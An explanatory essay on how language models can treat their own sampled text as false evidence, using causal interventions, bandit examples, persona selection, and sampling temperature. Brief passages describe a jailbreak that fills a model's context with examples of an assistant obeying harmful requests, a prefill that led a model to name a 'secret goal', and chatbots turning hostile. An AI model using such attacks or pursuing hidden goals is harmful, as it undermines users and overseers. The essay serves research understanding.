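# Self-generated text as false evidence in language models

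## How a language model predicts text, writes it and infers who is speaking

A language model is a computer program that estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. It can also write by picking a word at random according to those estimates, adding it to the text, and estimating again. After the first step, the model's input includes text that it produced itself, its "own text". Human writing contains many clues about who its authors were and what they knew. A model that has learned to use these clues may also use them when they appear in its own text, even though no informed author put them there.

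*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imagined conversation between a customer and a fast-food AI. The customer asks what is on the menu, and the AI says cheeseburgers. The customer objects that it's tacos, and the AI agrees. When the customer asks again, the AI says cheeseburgers. The customer repeats the correction and the AI agrees again, but it still says cheeseburgers the next time it is asked.

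Ortega and colleagues argue that the AI's own sentences went back into its input, where they counted as evidence just as the customer's did. A person who states what is on a menu has usually seen it, so in human text the statement is good evidence. The AI had not seen a menu and had only sampled a likely sentence. They call the resulting error an auto-suggestive delusion, or self-delusion. Their case rests on a causal argument. The conversation is invented and proves little by itself, since a system with a strong habit of answering "cheeseburgers", or one that lost track of the correction, could produce the same lines.

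The word "delusion" has other uses in this field. In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) apply it to factual errors that a model makes with unusual confidence. A wrong answer counts if the model's confidence in it exceeds its average confidence in correct answers. They found that wrong statements in the training data make such errors more common, which can happen without any influence from the model's own text. People also use the word for false beliefs that chatbot users hold. An auto-suggestive delusion differs from both because it is defined by its origin in a model treating its own output as if it came from someone who knew.

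### The generation loop

Language models work with tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the model's job as answering one question over and over: given this sequence of tokens, which tokens are likely to come next, assuming that the sequence comes from the same source as the mass of public text on the internet? In symbols, the model supplies

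P(w<sub>n+1</sub> | w<sub>1</sub> … w<sub>n</sub>),

the probability of each possible next token w<sub>n+1</sub> given the n tokens so far, which together make up the context. Developers train the model by showing it existing text and adjusting it to reduce its prediction errors.

*Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) describes the usual steps a language model takes to write text. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains tens of thousands of tokens. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The model then draws a token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the context. The process repeats until the model draws a special token that marks the end of the text.

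Suppose the context is "On the menu today we have", and the model gives a fair amount of probability to both "cheeseburgers" and "tacos". It samples "cheeseburgers". The word becomes part of the context, and the model conditions every later prediction on it. A second run from the same starting point might produce "tacos" and continue just as smoothly, although nothing in the restaurant has changed.

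In a chatbot, the context begins with instructions and grows turn by turn with the user's messages and the model's replies. Labels can show which character is speaking in each turn, but someone else may have written the words. The formula above doesn't distinguish words that the model sampled from words that came from outside. Ortega and colleagues point out that a standard sequence predictor treats both the same way, as symbols.

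### Inferring an author from the text

Much of what shapes a text never appears in it. A restaurant review depends on how the meal tasted, and a physics explanation depends on whether the writer knows physics. Statisticians call such an influence a latent variable. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) includes one in its theory of language models by treating each document as if it were produced in two stages. First, a latent context is drawn at random for the whole document. Then the words are drawn one at a time, with probabilities that depend on that context.

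If text arises like this, guessing the latent variable helps to predict the next word. The correct way to guess is Bayes' rule. It multiplies each candidate author's probability before any reading by the probability that this author would have written the words on the page, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Authors who would readily have written those words gain probability and the others lose it. This update is called conditioning on the words.

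*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes an imaginary encyclopedia in which each article is a list of statements written by a single author. A third of the authors believe one set of statements, A, and another third believe a different set, B. The remaining third, type O, believe everything in both sets, including statements that contradict each other. If we assume, for simplicity, that the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, and that authors pick at random from what they believe, then an A-author always writes A-statements, a B-author never does, and an O-author does half the time. The table gives the probabilities for a reader who has seen only A-statements so far.

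| A-statements read so far | Author is type A | Author is type B | Author is type O | Next statement comes from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 0% | 33% | 83% |
| 2 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 90% |
| 5 | 97% | 0% | 3% | 98% |

The second row shows the rule applied after one A-statement. The three types have weights in the ratio 1 to 0 to ½, which rescale to two thirds, zero and one third.

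Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 such articles, each ten statements long, with no information about who wrote which. The network still learned to encode the author's type. A linear readout of its internal state at the fifth token identified the type with 98% accuracy on new articles. Under the simplifications above, and counting each statement as one token, the best possible accuracy after five statements is 47/48, or about 98%. The encoding also affected what the network wrote. When Andreas set the internal state to its average value for A-type articles, 89% of the resulting text was A-type.

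When the network writes an article from scratch, its first statement is equally likely to be an A-statement or a B-statement. If it is an A-statement, the next prediction follows the second row of the table and gives another A-statement a probability of 83%, just as if an author with A-type beliefs had probably written the first, although there was no such author. As Andreas describes it, a person's beliefs come before the words, whereas sampling adds information about the speaker to the context bit by bit and at random. The later text looks the same either way. The network needs this behavior to write articles like the ones it learned from. Its samples split 31%, 33% and 36% among the three types, close to the mix in the training data. If it had ignored its own earlier statements, nearly every article would have read like an O-author's.

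In his example with ordinary language, a model writes "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and then happens to sample "sentient". To continue plausibly, it has to predict what else a believer in sentient rutabagas would write.

Real language models do something similar, though less reliably. Andreas describes an experiment in which Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a model on the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit learned to track whether the reviewer liked the product, and it predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy. Setting that unit high made the model write favorable reviews, and setting it low made it write hostile ones. Andreas also quotes a sample from a 2022 model in which the narrator never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, but also ate it all the time as a child because her mother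 made it. A coherent author would not make both claims, so the model's inference about who is speaking can fail even within a few lines.

### Personas, base models and assistants

A model's persona is the character or kind of author whose text it is producing. Shanahan and colleagues compare a persona to the secret object in a game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then asks it yes-or-no questions. A human player would choose an object and stick to it, but they say the chatbot has not chosen one and generates each answer to fit the earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the answers equally well. This would not happen if the model could write down an object in hidden notes at the start. They argue that a persona works the same way,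 because the model begins with a spread of possible characters and the conversation narrows it.

Their account is mainly about base models, which developers have trained only to predict text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains how developers turn a base model into a commercial assistant. A base model already acts as a crude assistant if its input looks like a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant and it has to fill in the assistant's next turn. Post-training then makes accurate and helpful replies more likely and harmful ones less likely.

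Marks and colleagues hold that post-training refines the assistant but that it remains a persona. The formal statement of *the persona selection model* is close to Bayes' rule. A base model has a probability distribution over personas. Each post-training example raises the probability of the versions of the assistant that would have replied that way, and the text of a particular conversation shifts the probabilities again. This would explain why attackers can sometimes get a model to break its rules by filling its context with examples of an assistant obeying harmful requests, since the examples are overwhelming evidence that this assistant obeys. It is unclear how far the account will hold. In a short version for general readers, *The persona selection model*, Anthropic notes that post-training grew substantially during 2025 and that longer post-training might make models less persona-like.

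The attackers' examples appear under the assistant's label, but the model did not write them. Researchers call text on-policy for a model if that model sampled it, and off-policy if it came from anywhere else, including another model. A prefill is off-policy text that someone places in the assistant's turn for the model to continue. Marks and colleagues describe a prefill that began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with half a sentence about taking care not to reveal its secret goal. The model completed the sentence by naming the goal as making paperclips, a stock example of what a misguided AI might pursue. They think it very unlikely that training had given the model this goal, and suggest that it drew on familiar stories about AI to find one that fit.

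Base models have had no occasion to learn the difference between on-policy and off-policy text. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, observe that during pretraining a model's outputs never return to it as inputs. Whatever it predicts, the next word it receives is the one in the document. Treating every word in the context as the work of the document's author is then the right policy, because it always is. Post-training might change this, they suggest, since it usually trains only the assistant's turns and often rewards results rather than resemblance to existing text. (The same gap between training and use gives rise to exposure bias, a separate problem in which a model performs worse because its own text differs from the human text it trained on.)

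### Reading a barometer and moving its needle

Whether a model should draw conclusions from its own words depends on the difference between seeing something happen and making it happen. Philosophers often explain this difference with a barometer. A falling barometer is a good sign that a storm is coming, but it does not cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) uses the example to introduce confounders. Low atmospheric pressure causes both the fall in the barometer and the storm, so the two occur together even though neither causes the other.

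A barometer reading is evidence about the pressure, and therefore the weather, because the pressure determines where the needle points. Someone who pushes the needle down by hand breaks that link and learns nothing about either from its new position. Pushing the needle is an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside and cutting it off from its usual causes. The variable keeps its usual effects, so an alarm wired to the needle will still ring.

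The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives a version closer to what a language model does. The experimenter sets the dial according to the output of a randomizing device, so its position is independent of the pressure and no longer correlates with storms. Similarly, a forecaster in a windowless room who thinks a storm is as likely as not might flip a coin, set the needle to "storm" because it came up heads, then look at the barometer and conclude that a storm is coming. The coin flip gave her no information about the weather, so she has no reason to change her original forecast.

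The fast-food AI is in a similar position. In conversations between people, the actual menu influences both what the employee says and what the customer can order, so the employee's words are evidence about the menu. When the model samples "cheeseburgers", the menu affects the choice only through what the earlier text revealed about it. Ortega and colleagues therefore propose treating the model's own words as interventions, written do(x) in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, while still treating the user's words as observations. A customer who says "tacos" may well have read the menu, so that sentence should count as evidence about it.

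## Why a model's own action is not evidence about what it cannot see

In *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, Ortega and Braun (2008) argue that a system should treat its own outputs as interventions. They give the example of a statistician who is modeling a series of numbers. She observes the first number, x<sub>1</sub>, and updates her beliefs about the process behind the series. Then she uses her model to simulate a second number, x<sub>2</sub>. She would not update her beliefs on x<sub>2</sub>, because it came from her own model and only reflects what she already believed.

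She can no longer leave x<sub>2</sub> out if the process waits for her number and produces the third one, x<sub>3</sub>, in response to it. The same response can mean different things after different inputs, so she needs x<sub>2</sub> to interpret x<sub>3</sub>. She has to treat x<sub>2</sub> as a cause of what came later but not as evidence about what came before, which is what treating it as an intervention does. Ortega and Braun's *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009) uses a similar example and concludes that it makes no sense to draw inferences from one's own actions.

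### The prize and the frog

Ortega and colleagues later reduced the problem to three variables. There are two boxes, one with a prize in it and the other with a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert who knows where the prize is opens that box. Let θ be the box with the prize, a the box that the expert opens, and o what the expert finds. Three rules describe the game:

- P(θ = 1) = P(θ = 2) = 1/2
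- P(a | θ) = 1 if a = θ, and 0 otherwise
- P(o = prize | θ, a) = 1 if a = θ, and 0 otherwise

Their product is the joint model, P(θ, a, o) = P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a). The causal graph has an arrow from θ to a, because the expert chooses based on where the prize is, and arrows from θ and a to o, because what the expert finds depends on both. Since θ influences both the action and the outcome, it is a confounder.

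Suppose that a program learns to predict this game from records that list the opened box and its contents but not θ. As a spectator it does as well as anyone could. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert has opened box 1, it predicts a prize, because this expert never opens the wrong box:

P(prize | a = 1) = P(prize | θ = 1, a = 1) P(θ = 1 | a = 1) + P(prize | θ = 2, a = 1) P(θ = 2 | a = 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1.

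Now the program plays in the expert's place, without being told where the prize is. It samples its choice from its own prediction of what the expert would do, which amounts to flipping a coin. If it picks box 1 and conditions on that choice, the calculation is the same as before, and it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1. It would do the same for box 2 if it had picked that one, but whichever box it picks will contain a frog half the time.

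To get the right answer, we cut the arrow from θ to a and leave the arrow from a to o in place. The choice then has no bearing on where the prize is, so θ keeps its original probabilities:

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2.

This is an instance of the back-door adjustment formula:

P(o | do(a)) = Σ<sub>θ</sub> P(o | θ, a) P(θ).

The "back door" is the path that runs from a to θ, against the arrow, and then to o. The formula closes this path by averaging over θ with the probabilities P(θ) instead of P(θ | a), the probabilities used in conditioning.

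The program can't determine from the records which calculation to use. Ortega and colleagues point out that the effect of an intervention depends on the causal graph as well as on the probabilities. If a host waited for the player to pick a box and then put the prize in it, the arrow would run from a to θ instead, and the choice would determine where the prize is. The records would still look exactly the same as the expert's.

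They would also never contain a frog. If the program opens box 1 and finds one, that history has probability zero under the expert, so conditioning on it means dividing zero by zero. The interventional calculation is still defined and puts the prize in box 2.

### The factor that the intervention drops

After the program has acted and seen the result, it can update its probabilities for θ in two ways (the sign ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one):

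Conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The two lines differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have chosen a if the hidden fact were θ. This factor is good evidence about θ when the expert chose a, but not when the program chose a without knowing θ, because the expert then made no choice. The action still appears in the last factor of both lines, so the program can learn from the action's results. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) restates the problem and traces the error to the same factor.

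Ortega and colleagues mention a possible parallel in the brain. When the motor system sends a command, it also sends a copy to the sensory system, which can then distinguish the body's own movements from outside events. This may be why people can't tickle themselves.

Ortega and Braun took the problem as further evidence that probability calculus alone cannot handle actions. A milder reading is that ordinary Bayes' rule also gives the interventional answer, provided that the model correctly describes who acted and what they knew. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) model separately how an expert's history and a learner's history are generated. The expert's actions depend on the hidden fact θ, while the learner's depend only on what the learner has seen so far. The probability of each learner action is therefore the same for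 every θ and cancels when we normalize. This is still hard to apply in practice, because a system that has only seen records of experts has learned only the expert's version of P(a | θ).

### A slot machine with five arms

In the box game, conditioning goes wrong in a single step. Ortega and colleagues use a longer game to show what happens when evidence from the outside world keeps coming in. The game is a multi-armed bandit, a standard test problem that resembles a slot machine with several levers, or arms. Theirs has five arms. One, chosen at random, gives a reward with probability 0.75, and each of the others does so with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it with probability 0.6, and each other arm with probability 0.1. The imitating program knows all these numbers but not which arm is best.

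Suppose the program's first pull produces no reward. If the program conditions on its own pull, the weight of the pulled arm is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03, and the weight of each other arm is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015. The weights total 0.09, so the pulled arm now has a probability of one third, even though it produced no reward. If the program treats its pull as an intervention, the factors 0.6 and 0.1 drop out. The weights become 0.05 for the pulled arm and 0.15 for each of the others, and the pulled arm's probability falls to 0.05/0.65, or 0.077.

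| Probability that the pulled arm is the best | Conditioning | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After one pull without a reward | 0.33 | 0.077 |
| After one pull with a reward | 0.82 | 0.43 |

When the program conditions on its own pulls, each pull multiplies the odds that the pulled arm, rather than any given other arm, is the best by 6, because the expert is six times as likely to pull the best arm as any given wrong one. A reward multiplies these odds by another 3, and no reward divides them by 3. A pull that earns no reward therefore still doubles the odds that the arm is the best.

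Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty pulls for each method, with arm 1 as the best arm. Under conditioning, one run settled on arm 1, one on arm 2 and one on arm 3. In the last of these, the program pulled arm 3 nineteen times and got five rewards, about as many as a wrong arm should give. From this history, we calculate that conditioning gives odds of about 31 billion to 1 that arm 3 is better than arm 1, which the program never tried. Intervening gives odds of about 20,000 to 1 that arm 1 is better. In the three runs with interventions, the program tried several arms first, and in each run it pulled arm 1 in at least four of the last five rounds. In one of these runs, it didn't try arm 1 until the eleventh pull.

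These runs are better as illustrations than as data. A program that imitates this expert should pull its favorite arm only 60% of the time, even when it is certain. The run that settled on arm 3 contains eighteen pulls of that arm in a row, which has a probability of at most 0.6<sup>18</sup>, or about 1 in 10,000. The code behind the runs may have differed from the printed description. But the general pattern doesn't depend on these runs. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) simulated the same bandit with the same numbers. The paper's conditioning program also tended to repeat its first action, and the intervening program came to behave like the expert.

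### When feedback corrects the error

Conditioning on one's own actions doesn't always do lasting harm. In the bandit, Vuorio and colleagues varied how consistently the expert picks the best arm and how reliably that arm pays. Conditioning did about as well as intervening when the expert was noisier than the machine. It failed when the machine was noisy and the expert comparatively consistent, because most of the apparent evidence then came from the program's own pulls.

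In the original bandit, pulling an arm multiplies the model's odds that the arm is best by 6, and a bad result divides them by 3, so the odds rise even when the pull fails. If the best arm paid with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.1, a bad result would divide the odds by 9, and a failed pull would lower them by a third overall.

The same comparison determines whether a program recovers from a mistake in the long run. Suppose the program is nearly certain that a wrong arm is best and imitates the expert on that basis. With the original payoffs, the odds it gives that arm over the truly best one grow by a geometric average of about 1.7 times per pull, so the mistake reinforces itself. With payoffs of 0.9 and 0.1, those odds shrink by an average of more than a quarter per pull, and the program eventually recovers.

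This suggests a sharp boundary between success and failure, and Swamy and colleagues found one. They ran a five-armed bandit for 2,000 steps over a range of error rates for the expert and for the feedback, averaging over 100 trials. With conditioning, a small change in either error rate could determine whether the program matched the expert or failed completely. In one failing case, the program picked an arm at random and kept pulling it, so it was right a fifth of the time, no better than chance. With intervention, the program matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information.

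The programs in these simulations applied Bayes' rule exactly, which neural networks might not do. Vuorio and colleagues trained networks to imitate experts in three simulated control tasks: a lunar lander with unknown engine controls, a running robot with an unknown target speed and a four-legged robot with an unknown goal. The experts knew the hidden facts, while the imitators got only noisy hints. These imitators did much worse than imitators that were given the hidden facts. Missing information doesn't explain the whole gap, because networks that saw only the hints came close to the better-informed imitators when the experts corrected them during training. In a similar running task, Swamy and colleagues found that imitators did worse on average when their input included the last few steps, even though those steps contained useful clues about the target speed.

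I expect some of this has a simpler cause. In tasks like these, an expert's next action usually resembles the last one, so a network can reduce its prediction errors by copying the previous action without inferring anything about hidden facts. The two explanations are hard to separate using performance scores alone.

Conditioning on an action is equivalent to intervening on it when no latent variable influences both the actions and what follows them, or when the program can observe that variable. A player who can see where the prize is learns nothing about its location from opening a box, so P(o | θ, a) and P(o | θ, do(a)) are equal. Many real tasks come close to the second case because the observations are informative enough to reveal the hidden variable.

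Ortega and Braun also address why nearly all methods in adaptive control work even though they condition on the agent's actions. They argue that the agent in these methods calculates the best policy and then adopts it with probability one. Its choice was never uncertain within the model, so it carries no information, and conditioning and intervening give the same result. The problem arises when a system samples its actions from a model that also predicts them.

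Vuorio et al. and Swamy et al. both assume that the hidden fact stays the same throughout an episode. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats both settings as special cases of a framework in which the hidden fact can change during an episode.

### Ideal predictors that model their own actions

Would a powerful enough predictor work out that its own actions are uninformative? *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a version of this question with AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI has unlimited computing power, considers every computable environment it might be in, and gives more weight to simpler ones. In its usual form, it predicts what it will perceive after each action, but not the actions themselves.

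Wyeth and Hutter's variant, joint AIXI, uses a single predictor for the whole sequence of actions and perceptions, much as a language model uses one for both sides of a conversation. A hypothesis about the world then gains weight whenever it predicted the agent's own actions well, which brings back the factor P(a | θ). They describe the result as a kind of evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would be a sign of. (Causal decision theory judges it by what it would bring about.)

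Wyeth and Hutter proved that this predictor can fail even in a simple environment where each perception just repeats the agent's last action, a 0 or a 1. For some sequences of actions, the probability it gives to the whole run of correct perceptions shrinks toward zero, while AIXI's usual predictor keeps that probability above a fixed positive number. The predictor's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than one. If we rescale them to add up to one, the predictor eventually learns any deterministic environment, whatever the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but they leave the question open.

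The positive result fits the bandit example, where reliable enough feedback overcomes the false evidence, but the result doesn't establish how long this takes. The negative result is limited because it assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and because no computer program could generate the harmful sequences. Joint AIXI would pick its own actions and might never produce such a sequence, so Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it would learn to behave well in practice.

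They also define a predictor that scores each hypothesis only on how well it predicted the perceptions, given the actions, which amounts to dropping P(a | θ). Up to a constant factor, this predictor always gives the true perceptions at least as much probability as AIXI's usual predictor.

### The same argument for words

For a language model, both actions and observations are tokens. Ortega and colleagues consider a text of four words. A user writes the first, x<sub>1</sub>, the model samples the second, x<sub>2</sub>, and the user writes the third, x<sub>3</sub>. The model then has to predict the fourth. Here θ stands for anything that the people who wrote the training text knew, felt or intended but that the model can't see. If people had written all three words, the correct update would be

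P(θ | x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, x<sub>3</sub>) ∝ P(x<sub>3</sub> | θ, x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>) P(x<sub>2</sub> | θ, x<sub>1</sub>) P(x<sub>1</sub> | θ) P(θ).

Since the model wrote the second word, it should be

P(θ | x<sub>1</sub>, do(x<sub>2</sub>), x<sub>3</sub>) ∝ P(x<sub>3</sub> | θ, x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>) P(x<sub>1</sub> | θ) P(θ).

The missing factor, P(x<sub>2</sub> | θ, x<sub>1</sub>), is the probability that an informed person would have written x<sub>2</sub>. The word x<sub>2</sub> still appears in the first factor, because the user's reply only makes sense as a reply to it.

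We can apply this to the fast-food conversation with made-up numbers. Suppose cheeseburgers and tacos are equally likely to be on the menu at first. Employees are 19 times as likely to name a dish when it is on the menu as when it isn't, and customers are 4 times as likely to make a correction when it is true as when it is false. The model samples "cheeseburgers" and the customer says it's tacos. If the model conditions on its own answer, the odds are 19 to 4 for cheeseburgers, or 83%. If it treats its answer as an intervention, only the customer's evidence counts, and the probability of cheeseburgers is 20%.

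This explains why a model might resist a correction, but not why the AI in the imagined conversation agrees and then relapses. If its agreement counted as much as its first statement, the two would cancel out and the customer's evidence would favor tacos over cheeseburgers. To get the relapse, we have to assume that agreeing with a customer is weaker evidence than an unprompted statement, perhaps because employees are often just being polite. If agreement counts for a factor of 2, the odds are 19 to 8 for cheeseburgers, which puts them back at 70%.

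*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which nobody corrects the model. The model is asked who wrote a research paper, lacks this information, and happens to guess "Maxwell". That answer is now part of its input, and the model may go on to write as if Maxwell were known to be the author.

Douglas and colleagues stress that a larger model or more data of the same kind wouldn't solve this. In the training data, a named author usually is good evidence, and the model learns this correctly. The mistake comes from using the same predictions after the model itself has supplied the name. Developers also can't simply delete the offending factor. They train the model to output the probability of the next word directly, so it has no separate term for P(x<sub>2</sub> | θ, x<sub>1</sub>), and they may not know what θ consists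 of. Ortega and colleagues instead propose changing the training so that an expert shows what they would have done in situations that the model's own actions created.

How much this matters depends on what else is in the context. If the restaurant's instructions to the AI include the menu, θ is no longer hidden, and the AI's earlier sentences add nothing to what it can infer about the food. Ortega and colleagues expect the largest errors when the context is ambiguous and the model can't gather more information. They also include the writer's intentions and emotional state in θ. The box game applies less clearly to these, because there is no hidden author for the model to be wrong about.

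## When learning about the author from one's own text is a mistake

A model can be wrong about a restaurant's menu because the menu exists before the model writes about it. When a model invents a text, there is no existing author for it to be wrong about. Suppose that a model with an empty context writes a short story, and the first paragraph happens to sound like a retired sailor. The rest of the story should sound like a retired sailor too, both because a reader would expect it and because it is consistent with probability theory.

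### Writing a document one word at a time

The probability of a whole document is a product of next-word probabilities, as *Power-SMC* (2026) sets out for language models:

P(w<sub>1</sub> … w<sub>T</sub>) = P(w<sub>1</sub>) × P(w<sub>2</sub> | w<sub>1</sub>) × … × P(w<sub>T</sub> | w<sub>1</sub> … w<sub>T−1</sub>).

A program that draws the first word from the first factor, the second word from the second factor, and so on therefore produces a correct random draw from the distribution over whole documents. Statisticians call this ancestral sampling. *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?* (2024) uses it to turn a model's next-token probabilities into distributions over complete answers and complete datasets. The method works only if each factor is conditioned on all the earlier words, including those the program drew itself.

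Suppose that author A wrote 60% of the training documents and author B wrote the rest. A uses a certain marker word at 70% of the places where it would fit, and B at 30%. If we pick an author and let that author write, the first two places both contain the marker with probability 0.6 × 0.7² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.33.

A model doesn't pick an author first, so it starts with the average of the two habits and writes the marker with probability 0.54. If it writes the marker and treats it as evidence about the author, as it would with anyone else's text, its probability for A rises to 0.78 and its probability of writing a second marker rises to 0.61. The chance of two markers is 0.54 × 0.61, which is again 0.33. A model that learned nothing from its own first word would use 0.54 both times and get 0.29, so it would write too few documents of the kind that A writes. In this setting, a model needs to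 condition on its own text to produce each kind of document at the right rate.

### Belief in a persona as a martingale

The same example shows how the model's belief about its persona moves. After one word, there are two possibilities:

| Next word | Probability | Belief in A afterwards | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Any other word | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Average | | | 0.60 |

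The belief always changes, but its average stays at 0.60. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is a martingale, and a gambler's wealth in a series of fair bets is the usual example. The result holds for any number of personas and any vocabulary. If we write h for the text so far and sum over the possible next words w,

Σ<sub>w</sub> P(w | h) × P(A | h, w) = Σ<sub>w</sub> P(A, w | h) = P(A | h).

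Although the belief in A doesn't shift on average, it goes to nearly one or nearly zero over a long text, because each marker multiplies the odds on A by 7/3 and each other word divides them by 7/3. It ends near one in 60% of runs and near zero in 40%. In a single transcript, the model will therefore seem to have convinced itself that it has a particular persona, even though it is sampling correctly. Showing a bias would require comparing many runs from the same starting point.

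This also bears on a conjecture in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, a blog post about chatbots that turn hostile. According to the post, a polite chatbot is a mixture of a truly polite persona and a hidden opposite that only pretends to be polite. Because the pretender also gives polite replies, they never rule it out, but a single rude reply permanently rules out the polite persona. The post concludes that a long enough conversation ends with the pretender.

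The asymmetry is real, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Suppose that the two personas start out equally likely, that the polite one is always polite and that the pretender is polite half the time. The next reply is polite with probability 0.75, which raises belief in the polite persona from 1/2 to 2/3. A rude reply lowers it to zero, so the expected belief is still 1/2. Over a long run, a rude reply comes in half of the conversations, which was the pretender's share at the start. In the rest, belief in the polite persona climbs toward certainty. People are more likely to share the conversations that turn rude, and the post's evidence consists of conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned rude and did not recover.

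The martingale result requires the model to see its whole history, so the conjecture holds up better if the model sees only part of it. If it sees only its last ten replies, its probability for the pretender can't fall below 1/1,025, however long it has been polite. Each further reply then has about a 1 in 2,050 chance of being rude, and with enough replies one will be.

### What sampling temperature does to belief

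It also requires each word to be sampled from the model's actual probabilities, and many applications change those probabilities first. They set a temperature τ, raise each next-word probability to the power 1/τ and rescale. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Lower temperatures favor likely words, and at zero the program always picks the most likely word.

At zero, the two-author model always writes the marker, because 0.54 is more than 0.46. That makes the marker likelier still at the next place. After three markers, the model's belief in A is 95%, and this happens in every run, although B wrote 40% of the training documents. Intermediate temperatures have a milder effect:

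| Temperature | Average belief in A after one word | Runs that settle on A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 72% |
| 0 | 0.78 | 100% |

Here the model's own text is misleading evidence, even though no hidden fact is involved. The model treats each marker as if an author had used it at that author's normal rate, when in fact the sampler had favored it. This steadily shifts the model toward whichever persona was already most probable.

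Lowering the temperature sharpens the choice of each next word without accounting for what can follow it. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that this differs from raising the probability of each whole document to a power and rescaling once, which would be the natural way to favor more probable documents. Suppose that 40% of answers begin with "Yes" and all continue in the same way, while 60% begin with "Well" and split evenly among three continuations. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers gives 0.16 for "Yes" and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for "Well", so "Yes" has a 57% chance after rescaling. Squaring word by word gives 0.16 and 0.36, so "Yes" has only a 31% chance. Methods exist for sharpening whole documents, but *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that they fail to sample accurately from the intended distribution with realistic amounts of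 computation.

### Users, facts and intended personas

Even at a temperature of 1, a chatbot samples only part of the document, because the user writes the rest. This does no harm if users respond as people in the training documents would, because the balance in the table above then holds for their words too. If they respond differently, the model's belief about the persona can drift. Suppose that people complain to persona A in 20% of their messages and to persona B in 60%. With belief in A at 0.6, the model assigns a 36% probability to a complaint. A complaint lowers the belief to 0.33, and any other message raises it to 0.75. If real users complain half the time whatever the assistant does, the belief falls to an average of 0.54 after one message. The users' messages cause this drift, but in a transcript it would look much like drift caused by the model's own words.

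Facts about the world are a more serious problem. In the game with the prize and the frog, a program that conditions on its own choice moves its probability for box 1 from 1/2 to either 1 or 0. Each happens half the time, so the average stays at 1/2 and the belief is a martingale. Yet in every run the program becomes certain of something it has no evidence for. If the program were inventing the game, including the contents of the boxes, the same certainty would be justified because it could then put the prize where it expected it to be. The calculation is the same in both cases, but only in the real game does something outside the text determine the answer.

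Developers who want a particular persona face a third difficulty. Exact sampling from the two-author model produces persona B in 40% of conversations, which matches the training data but doesn't help a company that promised A. The main remedy is to raise the initial probability of A. If post-training raises it to 99%, one word that isn't the marker lowers A's probability only to 97.7%, and it takes a surplus of six such words to make B more likely than A. The model still settles on B in one run out of a hundred.

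### What it costs to intervene on every word

A model could avoid the question of when to learn from its own text by treating everything it writes as an intervention. But without other evidence, its belief in A would then stay at 0.6. It would sample each word from a 60:40 mixture of the two authors, which is equivalent to drawing a new author before every word.

Ortega and colleagues point out that in games this procedure is Thompson sampling, a method for learning by trial. The player guesses the hidden state from its current beliefs, acts as an expert would if the guess were right, and then guesses again. This works well on the five-armed slot machine because the rewards gradually narrow the guesses. A model writing a story alone gets no outside feedback that could narrow its guesses.

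In a text with 100 places for the marker, A would use it about 70 times and B about 30 times, each with a standard deviation of less than five. The intervening model would use it about 54 times in nearly every text, which neither author would plausibly do. The text would still be grammatical, because each new author reads the words so far and continues from them. But the narrator's age, nationality and opinions could change in the middle of a sentence.

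### Latent variables that the writing settles

The version of the box game in which a host puts the prize in whichever box the player picks offers a way to tell the cases apart. Ortega and colleagues remark that in that version

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ | a),

and conditioning gives the right answer. They don't apply the remark to personas, but it carries over. A model that invents a narrator is in the host's position as well as the player's, since its early words help to determine who the narrator will turn out to be.

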